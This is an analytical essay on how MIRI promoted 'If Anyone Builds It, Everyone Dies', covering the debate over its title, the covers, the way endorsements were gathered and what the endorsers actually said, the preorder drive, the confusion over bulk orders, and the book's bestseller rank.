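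Readers of Soares's announcement disagreed about whether the title would drive people away. One took it to imply about 90% confidence in extinction, and said that fewer than 1% of researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, were that confident. This reader expected almost everyone to "bounce off" the title and suggested "If anyone builds it, we lose control" as easier to defend. Someone replied that most possible buyers have no firm opinion, and that the title *The Myth of the Rational Voter* would have intrigued him in a bookshop before he knew anything about the subject. Another reader thought any presentation of the idea would sound alarmist, so the authors might as well use plain words that nobody could misunderstand. The first reader granted that the book could become a bestseller even if 99% of people bounced off.

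MIRI defends the title by saying that it does not express complete certainty. *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post published after the book, quotes a passage of the online supplement that compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. Nobody would add that a doctor might conceivably save the friend. The comparison explains why the authors left out the qualifications, but it assumes what is in dispute, because the friend already knows that poison kills people, while someone who picks up the book has yet to decide whether superintelligence would.

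The post's author puts the chance that everyone would die at only about 60%, but thinks the title was a reasonable choice for people as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares. He says "maybe" to a title that more of their allies could have supported, such as "If anyone builds it, everyone loses". But he says the two had already toned themselves down for about eight years because people told them they were bad at public relations, and they felt this had gone badly. He also thinks an extreme demand can make a moderate one look sensible. That can happen, but a reader who finds the extreme demand absurd may dismiss the moderate one too. An AI researcher who commented on the post thought Yudkowsky and Soares were defending a probability of more than 98%, when more than 20% would have been far easier to defend and enough for many of the same conclusions.

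The remaining objection was that bluntness working in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023. The drafter of SB 1047 made this point, despite finding the endorsements for the book surprising enough to be "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window. One commenter, who had helped write a report on AI mostly in 2023, had met fierce resistance behind the scenes to printing words like "extinction" or even "AGI", but by 2025 whole government offices took the subject seriously.

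Shlegeris thought the Overton window had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares agreed in part, but he noted that he had been well received in Washington in 2023, and he gave some credit to people who had spent two years making the case bluntly. In the comments on *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, someone who had helped MIRI find endorsers guessed that the book would have received roughly the same endorsements in 2021. If so, the endorsements support Soares's view that people would have listened earlier, but they are poor evidence that anything had changed.

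Timing matters a lot for SB 1047 but much less for the launch, because MIRI needed bluntness to work only in 2025.

### Subtitles and covers

The American subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, repeats the title's claim and makes clear that "it" is superhuman AI. The British subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, presents the book as an argument and does not mention death. A British reader called the British subtitle "a breath of stale air" and asked why the two differed. Someone on the book's side replied that subtitles and covers have to satisfy many people, that authors rarely have the final say over artwork, and that each publisher had presumably judged its own market. The milder subtitle does not seem to reflect any wish to soften the message, since the British sales copy calls superintelligence "a global suicide bomb".

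The covers drew more complaints than the subtitles. The American cover has a white title on black, with the subtitle in grey and a red glow behind part of it. Several readers thought it looked cheap, and one at first assumed the book was self-published. The most detailed critic objected that the authors' names were too large for two people most shoppers had never heard of, and that the red made the words "kill us all" harder to read. This critic argued that if the cover accounted for a fifth of the book's effect, it would be worth spending well over $100,000 on it. A former graphic designer posted three alternatives, and another reader replied that they made the book look like fiction.

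Defenders of the cover pointed out that Madeleine Albright's *Fascism: A Warning* and Bill Gates's *How to Avoid a Climate Disaster* have similarly plain covers, and that a large publisher employs professionals. Critics were not persuaded, arguing that large companies often produce bad designs. British readers disagreed about the UK cover, which shows an "esc" key. One thought it suited British nonfiction, and another took it for a placeholder.

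None of this shows whether the covers reduced sales. The people complaining already knew the authors, and many had just preordered. As one of them wrote, the publishers should have been trying to please people who buy books in airports. In Manifold's *Yudkowsky & Soares change the book cover* (2025), a play-money prediction market, traders bet on whether the American cover would change before release. It did not change significantly. The British cover changed slightly, and one trader thought the new version was a clear improvement.

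The blunt title may also have made the endorsements more valuable. Bourgon wrote in MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that he had expected few people to endorse a book with such an "unapologetically blunt title", even if they found the threat credible. Readers on LessWrong said that a title like this makes people wonder whether the author is a crank, and that a recommendation from a well-known person who clearly isn't one is among the quickest ways to settle the question. The same endorsements would have been unsurprising on a book with a milder title, such as *The AI Crucible*.

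This is plausible, so the title and the endorsements have to be judged together, because without the endorsements the title might well have looked like the work of cranks. But people can endorse a book without agreeing with its title. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended it as an account of risks that AI "could pose to humanity". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction. A shopper who sees only their names beside the title will probably assume they agree with it.

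## How the endorsements were gathered

MIRI chose most of its possible endorsers by how much their names would help, one of its employees wrote on LessWrong in June 2025. Apart from "the usual suspects", such as the physicist Max Tegmark, who was already on record as worried about AI, MIRI mostly sent the manuscript to people whose opinions on the subject it did not know. Bernanke, Shanahan, the geneticist George Church, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier and Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, all endorsed the book, though the employee would have bet against each of them doing so.

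MIRI cared most about Washington, so Soares asked the friend who had helped draft SB 1047 which endorsements would impress people there. Bourgon wrote in *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he had passed on many of the advance copies himself. MIRI could circulate only a limited number, so he also asked LessWrong readers for introductions to important public figures, policy analysts and policymakers.

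The deadline for printing a blurb in or on the book was 30 May 2025, about two weeks after MIRI announced it. MIRI could still use later blurbs on its website and in publicity. Several that it presented as new on publication day probably came after the deadline, including those from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and from Fiona Hill, a former senior director at the White House National Security Council.

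### Who answered

Soares described the response group by group in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*.

| Whom MIRI approached | Examples he gave | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Very famous people, by cold email | Barack Obama, Oprah Winfrey | Few replied |
| People MIRI could reach through distant acquaintances | Bernanke, Church, the actor Stephen Fry | Almost all thought the issue important, and most gave a solid endorsement |
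| A tier of media personalities | None | They do not endorse books, but many offered interviews |
| People who work in AI | None | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | None | Most declined to comment, and some praised the book in private |
| National security professionals | Shanahan | Six of about seven gave some kind of praise |

These are impressions rather than response rates. Soares says that MIRI tried to keep a table of its attempts, but that it "quickly devolved into chaos". He could not recall a failed approach through a distant acquaintance, though he assumed there were a few. In at least one case, someone tried to reach Obama through Bernanke and failed.

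The book reached Bernanke through a chain of personal connections. A person helping MIRI had grown up near Washington with the son of an economist whom all the famous economists know, and the two friends still play board games online every week. When the search for blurbs began, the helper passed on an advance copy, which led to a recommendation to Bernanke. The helper thought many people are about two steps from someone like this and could find the connection with some thought and effort.

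The effect of the book is hard to separate from the effect of the introduction. An email from a stranger to Obama probably never reaches him, so his silence is not evidence of his opinion of superintelligence. A manuscript from a friend's son is much more likely to be read, and the reader may feel somewhat obliged to say something kind about it. The high response among distant acquaintances, which Soares took as support for bluntness, could also mean that people are readier to do favours for friends of friends.

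Most people who work in AI would not comment on the book, although they are the group best placed to judge its argument. Most of the endorsers who had been in the industry had left the relevant job. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Emmett Shear ran it for a few days as interim chief executive. The officials who endorsed the book had also retired or moved on, while many serving officials in the executive branch and Congress would at most praise it in private.

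Fear of speaking out is probably part of the reason, but AI developers may also decline because they think the book is wrong and see no reason to start a quarrel. Six months later, in December 2025, MIRI reported that various members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, but it did not name them.

### Seven people in national security

The national security professionals impressed Soares most, and they are the only group for which he gave numbers. He thought MIRI had approached only seven. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave a qualified statement, and the seventh said they had no time, which Soares admitted may have been a polite way of saying they weren't interested.

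This count is hard to match to names. In June, Bourgon published blurbs from four people with national security careers: Shanahan, Spaulding, Jon Wolfsthal, who was President Obama's senior adviser on nuclear security, and R.P. Eddy, a former director at the National Security Council. If Shanahan was the qualified one, the other three would be among the five who gave strong praise. Hill and Emma Sky, a senior fellow at Yale's school of global affairs, could be the remaining two, but MIRI did not publish their blurbs until September, when it called them new, so they may have arrived after Soares made his count.

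There is also one candidate too many. The national security section of MIRI's page *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists Shanahan, Spaulding, Wolfsthal, Eddy and Brooke Taylor, chief executive of the company Defending Our Country. It leaves out Hill and Sky. If Taylor was among the original seven, MIRI must have approached at least one of the others later, bringing the total above seven by publication day. Or one of the five may have praised the book without agreeing to a public blurb. MIRI has not published a final count.

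Soares counted people who gave the book "strong praise," whether or not they agreed with it. Spaulding has to be one of the five however the match is made, and she said explicitly that readers need not agree with the book.

Even if the count of five strong endorsements from seven people is right, it doesn't show how common that view is in national security, because MIRI did not choose the seven at random. It picked people whose names would help and whom somebody could reach, and nearly all the people whose careers it published had left government. Wolfsthal now directs work on global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, so his daily work concerns catastrophes in a way that most officers' or analysts' work does not. The employee who described MIRI's method had expected Eddy to agree with the book, though not to say so in print. If the seven had been drawn at random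 from everyone who works in national security, five strong endorsements would rule out near-universal scorn, but they would still be compatible with anywhere from about 29% to about 96% of the profession feeling the same way (an exact 95% confidence interval).

The seven are much better evidence for the smaller claim that a former White House official can publicly recommend a book with this title, which takes only one example to establish. Showing this may be most of what MIRI needed, because a nervous official wants to know whether anyone respectable has already done so. Besides giving a blurb, Wolfsthal shared the book's announcement on LinkedIn and later interviewed Soares in front of an audience at a Washington bookshop.

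### What the endorsers said

Wolfsthal also comes closest to accepting the thesis. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares make a compelling case that artificial general intelligence will "almost certainly" lead to human annihilation, and he called on governments to act together. Several others treat the danger as real without saying how likely it is. Tegmark calls the competition between AI developers a "suicide race". Church says the book shows how to prevent superhuman AI "from killing us all", and Hill calls it a plea to step back from "the brink of self-annihilation". Kokotajlo gives a figure, 70%, but it is his confidence that the reader will one day admit that everyone should have listened to Yudkowsky and Soares.

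A larger number of the experts, including Bernanke, recommended the book without saying whether they believed it. Spaulding wrote that the issue demands attention and that "you don't have to agree with the prediction or prescriptions". Joan Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Yale, thought it worthwhile for anyone following the debate about "whether and how to regulate AI", which is far less than calling for a worldwide halt. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said it explains why many people consider superintelligence uniquely risky. The philosopher Huw Price invited people to read it and "tell us what they get wrong".

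Bengio's blurb is among the mildest. He called the book a "thought-provoking scenario" that helps to bring out critical risks and questions. He may have had reservations about the book's certainty, or he may just write cautious blurbs. He can hardly doubt that superintelligence is dangerous, since that autumn, according to NonZero Newsletter, he signed a public statement opposing its development unless people can be confident that it will be safe.

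Only Shanahan put his doubt about extinction in his blurb. He allowed that it might be a failure of imagination on his part, and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration anyway. Schneier did not mention his doubts in his blurb, where he called the book "sober but highly readable" and said that sceptics and believers both need to understand its arguments. But he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* in 2023 that he did not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. One long-time reader of his blog, who would have described him as scornful of such worries, was surprised to see his name among the endorsements.

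Schneier wrote that post just after signing a statement on extinction risk that the heads of the AI companies also signed. He had taken it to mean that AI is a risk to take seriously but not panic over, and the headlines about extinction surprised him. Endorsers can easily read a text more mildly than its authors do, and some of the book's endorsers probably did.

The entertainers were generally warmer than the experts. Fry, who says he has read scores of books on the subject, called it the most important book he had read for years. The actor Mark Ruffalo wrote that unchecked superhuman AI "poses an existential threat", and the musician Grimes placed the authors' work at "the current forefront of both philosophy and political theory". These endorsers bring an audience but don't have much authority on whether the argument is correct. The comedian Patton Oswalt seems to have come away with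 nearly the opposite of the book's message. He wrote that it is "too late to stop" AI and recommended the book as a "handy survival guide", whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is still time to stop superintelligence and that nobody will survive it otherwise.

No endorser on MIRI's full list, or among those it added in September, mentions a moratorium, ban or treaty. Eddy, Oswalt and Shanahan all use the word "guardrails", which could cover almost any regulation. The blurbs therefore show much wider support for worrying about superintelligence than for the remedy the authors propose.

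MIRI also shortened many of the blurbs, as publishers usually do. On a second page, *Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Spaulding no longer tells readers that they need not agree, Schneier no longer mentions sceptics, and Kokotajlo says only "Everyone should read this book." Wolfsthal's blurb is blunter because it now opens with his remark about annihilation, which was an aside in a longer argument about AI companies' incentives. To its credit, MIRI kept Shanahan's doubt in both versions. Still, someone who glanced at the short page would think the endorsers agreed with the authors, and with each other, more than they do.

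While the book was on preorder, MIRI opened its home page with endorsements from Schneier, Tegmark, Spaulding and Fry. The American publisher's page leads with Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog *Wait But Why*, and Penguin's *Nate Soares* page, for British readers, starts with Fry. Neither publisher put a general or a White House official first, presumably because they wanted to sell books to the public, while MIRI also wanted to reassure people in Washington.

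### From Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon

After publication, MIRI began collecting recommendations from people who had not written blurbs. In December it said the endorsers ranged "from Whoopi Goldberg to Matt Yglesias to Steve Bannon". Goldberg is an actor who co-hosts the daytime talk show *The View*, Yglesias is a liberal columnist, and Bannon is Donald Trump's former strategist. If MIRI's description is accurate, the range is impressive for a subject many people still regard as eccentric. However, Goldberg's and Bannon's statements are less clear than the list suggests.

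On 15 October 2025, MIRI (2025) announced on Bluesky that Goldberg had recommended the book on *The View*, but it did not quote her. TV Insider's *‘The View’: Whoopi Goldberg Calls Out Joy Behar for Major Faux Pas* reports that she had told viewers in July, "I don't like AI, personally", and gave Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as her example. Someone who dislikes AI for that kind of reason could recommend the book without having any opinion about superintelligence. MIRI can fairly count her as recommending the book, but nothing it published shows that she accepts the book's thesis.

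More is on record for Bannon. On 20 September, MIRI quoted his programme, *War Room*, on which the authors had just appeared. The speaker called the book "a must read for every person in this nation" and "a landmark book everyone should get and read". MIRI credited the programme and did not name Bannon, though as host he is the most likely speaker. The quoted remarks are a strong recommendation, but they do not include the claim that everyone will die.

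Bannon's later behaviour suggests he meant it. He signed the same autumn statement against superintelligence as Bengio. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter telling the president to vet AI systems before release, although the White House preferred light regulation. But Axios also reported that he had been warning his audience for more than a year about the jobs AI might destroy, so he was already hostile to the AI industry before the book came out. Vetting is also a far smaller demand than a halt. The book probably gave him another argument for a campaign he had begun for other reasons.

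Broad coalitions may usually form this way, and MIRI does not need Goldberg and Bannon to share its reasons. But the endorsers are a more varied group than the people who hold MIRI's view.

### The dispute over filtered evidence

Bourgon wrote in June that the book was getting a "remarkably strong reception". A commenter on LessWrong objected that this was not evidence of anything, because MIRI had sent the book to famous people through its connections and then reported the ones who liked it. The commenter argued that MIRI would have to send it to sceptics to learn something.

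Another reader answered that people learn from filtered evidence all the time, as when employers call references the applicant chose. The critic thought this comparison failed because an applicant has only a few former bosses to choose from, and they know his work well. An author can hire a publicity firm and approach as many celebrities as he likes, most of whom are in no position to judge whether the book is correct. In the critic's view, this is why sensible people ignore book blurbs. The critic withdrew the claim that blurbs are no evidence at all, since a book that nobody would praise would presumably be worse, but still considered them very weak evidence.

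MIRI's employee replied that the filter was less severe than this, because MIRI had not sent the book to very many people, most of them were not known sympathisers, and few had reacted badly. The employee conceded that some of those who never answered might have read the book and disliked it. That concession matters a lot because people usually decline a blurb request by not answering, whereas a reviewer who dislikes a book can say so in print. MIRI itself said that journalists' reactions were often polarized, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. The blurbs contain almost none of that disagreement, although famous economists and generals are unlikely to be so much easier to convince than journalists.

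A more careful defence of Bourgon came from a commenter who had watched people in AI safety try and fail for years to get similar endorsements for their projects. He agreed that the blurbs are "extremely little" evidence that the book is correct and would have liked a more prominent warning about the filtering. But he thought Bourgon was excited that the Overton window had moved. If respected people used to refuse and now agree, it has become easier to associate publicly with the subject, whether or not the book is right about superintelligence.

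This seems partly right. The blurbs are direct evidence of what the endorsers will say in public, however they were selected. It is less certain that they show a change in what people will say. The earlier failures are one person's recollection, and those projects may have lacked a finished book, a major publisher or a personal connection like the friend whose father knows Bernanke. The helper who provided that connection also guessed that the blurbs would have been much the same in 2021. Hundreds of people, including Schneier, had already signed the statement on extinction in 2023.

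One reader who thought the blurbs useful to newcomers compared them with those for two books that had sold well but that he considered bad. He found no blurbs for *The Population Bomb*, which predicted mass famine, and for *The Body Keeps the Score*, about trauma, he found blurbs only from a couple of psychiatrists he had never heard of. He acknowledged that two books prove little. The comparison also addresses only whether the blurbs are unusual, and the critic's point was that unusual blurbs may just reflect unusual effort.

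The disagreement would matter less if everyone remembered what the blurbs were for. One reader wanted MIRI to get the book to Pope Leo XIV, who has spoken about AI. When others began discussing how much his approval would prove, the reader explained that its purpose was to show Catholics that the head of their church was interested in a subject they had associated with very nerdy corners of the internet. It wasn't supposed to prove anything. That was what MIRI's strategy required of an endorser, so Bernanke's one-word blurb, "Recommended", was worth having even though he is no expert on AI.

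There is some sign that the endorsements influenced people who decide what others hear. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, introduced Soares by telling listeners they might be surprised at "the range of prominent figures" who think Soares worth hearing. He also called the idea of a halt controversial.

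### Whether endorsements sell books

Economists have found it difficult to measure the effect of an endorsement because companies decide when to buy one. A publisher may spend more on a book that is already selling, or on one that is failing, and either would bias a simple comparison of sales with and without a celebrity endorsement. Garthwaite (2014), in *Demand Spillovers, Combative Advertising, and Celebrity Endorsements*, avoided this problem by studying Oprah Winfrey's book club. Winfrey chose the books herself, took no payment and followed no regular schedule, so publishers could neither influence nor predict her choices. Garthwaite could therefore attribute a jump in a book's weekly sales after her announcement to her endorsement.

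Using US sales records from 2001 to 2011, which cover 25 of Winfrey's selections, Garthwaite estimated that sales rose by about 6,000% at the peak, in the week after the endorsement. The effect then faded gradually but was still large more than six months later. Other books by the same authors also sold better. A smaller club run by the *Today* show had large effects too, so the effect was not unique to Winfrey. Garthwaite also cites a study by Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010), in which a positive review in the *New York Times* raised sales by between 32% and 52%.

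Very little of this applies to a blurb. Winfrey recommended a book to a national television audience, most of whom had not been thinking about it, and then devoted an episode to discussing it. Her selections were novels, classics and memoirs, which people read for pleasure. A line from Bernanke mainly reaches people who have already picked up the book or opened its web page. The closest match in MIRI's campaign is Goldberg's recommendation on *The View*, and comparing weekly sales before and after it would be the best available test. The praise on *War Room* came in the first week of publication, along with CNN, ABC and everything else MIRI had arranged for that week, so nobody could isolate its effect. MIRI also wrote to Winfrey, without success.

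Garthwaite's other main result, which should interest MIRI more, is that Winfrey's endorsements did not noticeably increase total book sales. Her viewers bought the selected title instead of a romance, a mystery or an action novel. Total sales of adult fiction may even have fallen slightly, perhaps because her choices were longer and harder than the books people would otherwise have read. An ordinary publisher would not mind taking customers from its competitors, and neither would MIRI if those customers had never heard of superintelligence. But if an endorsement only moves a buyer from one book about the dangers of AI to another, nobody learns anything new. Garthwaite mentions a survey in which half of consumers said they notice an endorsement only when the type of product already interests them. If book buyers are similar, famous names on the cover would have the most effect on people who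 were already looking at books about AI, and MIRI would need television or word of mouth to reach the rest.

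## The preorder drive and the work asked of supporters

MIRI wanted famous endorsers to reassure strangers. It also had a large group of people who had followed its work for years and wanted the book to succeed. When preorders opened in May 2025, MIRI asked these people to "shock the world with preorders" and told them that few other authors had a community that could do anything comparable.

### Why MIRI wanted people to buy early

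Soares explained the reasoning behind the preorder drive on LessWrong on 14 May and credited it to his publishers. Bestseller lists count preorders as first-week sales, so four months of orders all count toward that week. First-week sales determine the book's rank, which he wrote has a big effect on how many people read it.

Early orders also affect how many copies the publisher prints. With a larger printing, shops have more stock, promote the book more and display it more prominently. The first printing was due in mid-June and the second in mid-July, so an order placed in May could help with both shops and bestseller lists, while one placed in August would mainly help with the lists.

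The philosopher William MacAskill had used the same reasoning in 2022 to promote his book about the long-term future. In *Announcing What We Owe the Future*, he worried that booksellers would see the book as "just another philosophy book", order few copies and make no effort to sell them. Shops had run out of *Superintelligence*, an earlier book about AI risk, after Elon Musk tweeted about it. Someone who worked on MacAskill's launch later said that a reprint can take more than a month.

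At least one real case supports the argument about stock, while the argument about rank depends on the publishers' word. They are in a good position to know, but neither Soares nor MIRI said how many extra readers a place on the list brings.

According to Soares, the publishers also said that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of reaching the bestseller list, depending on the competition, and that 20,000 would be "a big deal". MIRI was a little more confident, calling a place on the list likely at 10,000 and almost certain at 20,000. It said that 50,000 would make the book "the talk of the town". Soares thought the lower figures were possible to reach and small enough for each order to make a difference.

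Supporters wanted to know how to make their orders count for as much as possible, and the answers show how little people who don't compile the bestseller lists know about how they work. Soares had heard that hardcovers count for slightly more than e-books. One commenter on his announcement called the list algorithms "secret and shifty" but gave the same advice. Another had never heard that the lists favour hardcovers, and thought the format mattered only because it helps the publisher gauge demand for printed copies.

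Someone else had read that preorders hurt a book on Amazon because its rankings reward sales after publication. The reply was that MIRI and the publisher had looked into this and still thought people should buy the book as soon as it occurred to them. That is probably good advice however the rankings work, since many people who plan to buy a book in four months will forget.

Supporters outside the United States could do less. A German reader who had ordered from a local bookshop was pleased to hear that the order counted, but a MIRI employee later wrote in *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that American preorders count most for the lists. Another reader could not find an e-book in Australia, a student in India could not afford the book, and a reader who refuses to buy copy-protected e-books was torn about whether to make an exception.

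### Blogs, events and a giveaway

MIRI mostly promoted preorders in places where people already knew the authors. After the LessWrong post and MIRI's own announcement, its book team asked Scott Alexander, who writes the popular blog *Astral Codex Ten*, to share news of the book in one of his open threads. He had already mentioned the book in his July links, where he told readers who support the cause that preorders help create buzz and interest booksellers.

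On 12 August the MIRI employee posted his appeal on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He did this on his own initiative, after noticing that nobody had posted about the book there.

People who preordered could also attend special events. Soares held a question session for them at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley for people who read and write blogs like these. In its summer newsletter, MIRI advertised two more, both online. The first, on 10 August, was a conversation between Soares and the blogger Tim Urban, followed by questions from the audience. The second was a September session with both authors. (The newsletter also invited people with design skills to enter a competition to make advertisements for the book.)

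The LessOnline session came early enough to affect the first printing. The August and September events came after both printing dates, so they could add to the first-week count but not to the early printings. Urban's readers are much more numerous and varied than LessWrong's, so if he told them about the event where he was a guest, it may have attracted people who had never heard of MIRI.

In late August, MIRI (2025) announced on Bluesky a draw for 50 advance copies, open to American users of Goodreads, a site where people rate and discuss books. This was the smallest part of the drive and the one most clearly open to strangers. It would not have raised first-week sales much, but winners might write early reviews.

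### About 5,000 preorders

The only preorder total made public during the drive was second-hand. In *What are we doing about the MIRI book inbound?*, an EA Forum user quoted a tweet that put preorders at around 5,000, "according to the q&a". The tweet added that 20,000 more would make the book a number one bestseller.

The tweet does not identify the question session. The MIRI employee had found no post about the book on the EA Forum when he wrote his own on 12 August, so the post quoting the tweet is probably later. If the tweet was recent when the user quoted it, the figure most likely comes from the session with Urban on 10 August. The September session is also possible, but LessOnline seems too early.

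Preorders had reached 5,000 by 10 August, nearly three months after they opened and about five weeks before publication. The publishers thought 10,000 would give the book a good chance of making a bestseller list and 20,000 would be a big success. MIRI's most ambitious figure was 50,000. At the same average pace, the total would have reached roughly 7,000 by publication day.

Preorders probably did not come in at a steady pace. The book was briefly in Amazon's top 400 in May, but around the same time one supporter found it at number 4,537. The strength of early orders surprised some of the publisher's staff, and in June MIRI wondered whether it could keep up the momentum or had just had a one-time boost. Orders may well have risen again in September, when the press coverage started.

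If the August date is right, the publisher cannot have seen many more than 5,000 preorders by mid-July, unless many buyers later cancelled. That also limits how much preorders can have affected the early printings, though those orders may still have been plenty for a first mass-market book by two authors most booksellers did not know.

The book could still make the list with fewer than 10,000 preorders, because the compilers also count copies sold during publication week. The forum user asked a chatbot, which guessed that 5,000 preorders would lead to between 8,000 and 15,000 first-week sales, and that books at the lower end of that range often enter the *New York Times* list between 8th and 15th. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reported that the book reached number 7 on the combined print and e-book list and number 8 on the hardcover list. The 5,000 figure therefore fits the outcome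 reasonably well, although the chatbot's guess is weak evidence and the figure itself is one person's report of what someone said at an event.

### The confusion about bulk orders

Soares warned against buying many copies to help the book up a bestseller list. A footnote to his announcement originally read, "Bulk preorders don't count, and in fact hurt." He did not say how many copies make a bulk order.

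One reader had just ordered ten copies to give away and called this the most cost-effective way to help he had seen in a long time. Another commenter quoted the footnote to him, and he replied, "Oops ok then i guess i will cancel my order". A third tried to reassure him, guessing that a few copies for friends and family would be fine and that the compilers would just filter out a large order meant to inflate sales. He or she added that the compilers are presumably vague about their rules on purpose.

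Soares then removed the words "and in fact hurt", so the footnote said only that compilers distinguish bulk preorders and discount them. A commenter who had seen only the new version insisted that the post had never said bulk orders hurt, and someone explained that the text had changed. A reader who shared an Amazon account with his family asked whether each of them would need a separate order, address or account, or even a different shop.

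In its own announcement, MIRI had also warned that bulk orders do not help, but had added in the same paragraph that buying some copies as gifts is "great". In June, MIRI acknowledged that the original warning had worried some people unduly. It said that orders of five to ten copies are generally fine, that nobody should buy copies purely to inflate the sales figures, and that anyone who needed many copies for an event should contact MIRI to be directed to the proper channel. By then the first printing was close or already past. In August, the MIRI employee on the EA Forum repeated that about ten copies were fine and said that compilers might penalize orders of more than 50. He also asked people to buy only copies that someone would read, since MIRI was not "trying to sell computer monitor stands".

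Only one person publicly said he planned to cancel, and he may have changed his mind after the reassurance. Others may have ordered one copy instead of five without saying so. The loss was probably small compared with 5,000 orders, but the people most likely to read a footnote about bulk orders are also the most likely to want several copies.

When MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* reached number 7 on the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list in 2022, the newspaper printed a dagger beside it, which means that "some retailers report receiving bulk orders". So a book with suspected bulk sales can still make the list. Nobody outside the newspaper can tell whether it also left some of the sales out of its count, which might have lowered the book's rank.

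The person who had worked on MacAskill's launch said the orders were for events and university reading groups. The team had encouraged groups to order early so the publisher would print enough copies, and these purchases were a minority of sales. A sceptical reader pointed out that "a minority" could mean 1% or nearly half.

Advice about bulk orders was easy to get wrong in this launch because MIRI wanted both a large printing and a good bestseller rank. A reading group that orders 50 copies in June gives the publisher a good reason to print more, but a list compiler may see the same order as an attempt to buy a higher rank. Simply encouraging or discouraging bulk orders would therefore have hurt one of MIRI's goals. Mox, an event space in San Francisco, ordered exactly 50 copies for an evening with Soares that it planned for October. Those copies were for people coming to hear him, so they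 were useful to MIRI whether or not the compilers counted them.

*Help me launch Obsolete*, an appeal for a later book about AI, offers groups discounts of 20% to 40%. It says that bulk orders are great for distribution but generally do not count towards bestseller rankings, so individual preorders help the launch most.

Distributing a book does not guarantee that people will read it either. One commenter on Soares's announcement suggested copying a Washington think tank that had delivered 535 copies of its new book to Congress, one for each member. Another replied that this is very common in Washington and that many of the copies end up in charity shops and free street libraries. The second commenter had such a book at home, with the letter to the congressman still inside.

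Some people thought that even the drive for individual orders was a little underhand. Traders on Manifold's *Will Yudkowsky and Soares' book get on the NYT bestseller list* (2025) put the chance at 60% at one point. When one of them asked why this was so much higher than for an ordinary book, another answered that there was a "coordinated effort by rationalists to manipulate the bestseller list". (Rationalists are the community around LessWrong.)

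"Manipulate" seems too strong. Authors commonly ask their fans to preorder, and MIRI repeatedly told people not to buy copies they did not want. But it did ask them to time their purchases to raise the book's sales rank, and a rank achieved that way is weaker evidence of how much the general public wanted the book.

### After publication

On publication day, MIRI reminded supporters that sales that week would still count together with the preorders, and suggested buying a few copies as Christmas presents. It also asked for reviews on Amazon and Goodreads, posts on social media, videos about the book's ideas, and essays about parts of the book or thoughts it had prompted. It said supporters should do whatever excited them, without worrying about a "Perfectly Polished PR Strategy".

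MIRI took more care with people who had large audiences. In May, Soares had offered to coordinate with anyone who had a big or interesting platform, so that their material would appear when the publicists thought it would have the most impact. He could give some of them an advance copy to help them prepare.

MIRI also wanted people to read the book together. It gave them discussion questions and invited groups to fill in a form if they wanted support, which might include free copies and help finding a discussion leader. This was probably the request least useful for the bestseller lists, since groups meeting in the autumn would add nothing to a count that closed in September, and free copies would not be ordinary sales. But a reading group gets people to finish the book and talk about it, which MIRI called one of its main goals.

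The forum user who quoted the 5,000 figure thought the book might bring many newcomers to AI safety, and suggested that groups offering courses and fellowships prepare a page for people who had just finished it. A commenter replied that these readers might need something different. MIRI thinks much of what people call AI safety work is useless or harmful, so readers convinced by the book might not want to join the usual programmes.

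### Old readers or new ones

MIRI wrote the book for people who knew nothing about AI, but it asked for preorders mainly from people who already knew the argument, so the drive could succeed without reaching anyone new. One EA Forum reader, slightly annoyed by all the promotion, asked whether the book would contain anything new for someone who had read nearly everything MIRI had published, along with its critics. A MIRI employee replied that there was a little. The reader decided to think it over and said he was looking forward more to the online material than to the book.

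The community was large enough to explain the early orders by itself. One trader on Manifold guessed that there were at least 20,000 rationalists and perhaps 100,000. Nobody has counted them, but at the lower figure, 5,000 preorders would have required one in four to order a copy, and half of them could have reached the publishers' first threshold. This made the plan realistic, but it also means that neither the preorder total nor a place on the list is good evidence that the book had reached the public.

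The same trader doubted that a loyal community would be enough to get the book onto the *New York Times* bestseller list. The trader cited a book marketing site's claim that the newspaper requires sales to be spread across the country and among different shops, and said that rationalists live overwhelmingly in the San Francisco Bay Area. If the site is right, the book's appearance on the list is some evidence of wider demand. But the newspaper does not publish its method, and supporters in other cities could have provided the spread.

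MIRI could answer that it does not matter who buys the first 10,000 copies if the book's first-week rank leads shops to stock it and journalists to write about it, and strangers then buy the next 10,000. A commenter under *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* asked what the rank meant for a book with so few Amazon reviews, and someone replied that bookshops give the list a decent amount of weight when they decide what to stock. That defence is reasonable, but it means the preorder drive should be judged mainly by later sales.

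Weekly sales figures would help most in telling whether the book reached new readers, especially if the publisher separated preorders from copies bought after publication. Supporters who preordered have no reason to buy again, so if the launch reached only them, sales would collapse in the second week. But sales of almost every heavily preordered book fall sharply after the first week, so the figures would have to be compared with those for other nonfiction books that had a similar share of preorders. A rise in sales after a television appearance would also point to new readers.

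Publishers Weekly (2025) listed ten hardcover nonfiction titles for the launch week, and the book was not on that list or the following week's. Public charts this short cannot show whether a book dropped from 11th to 100th.

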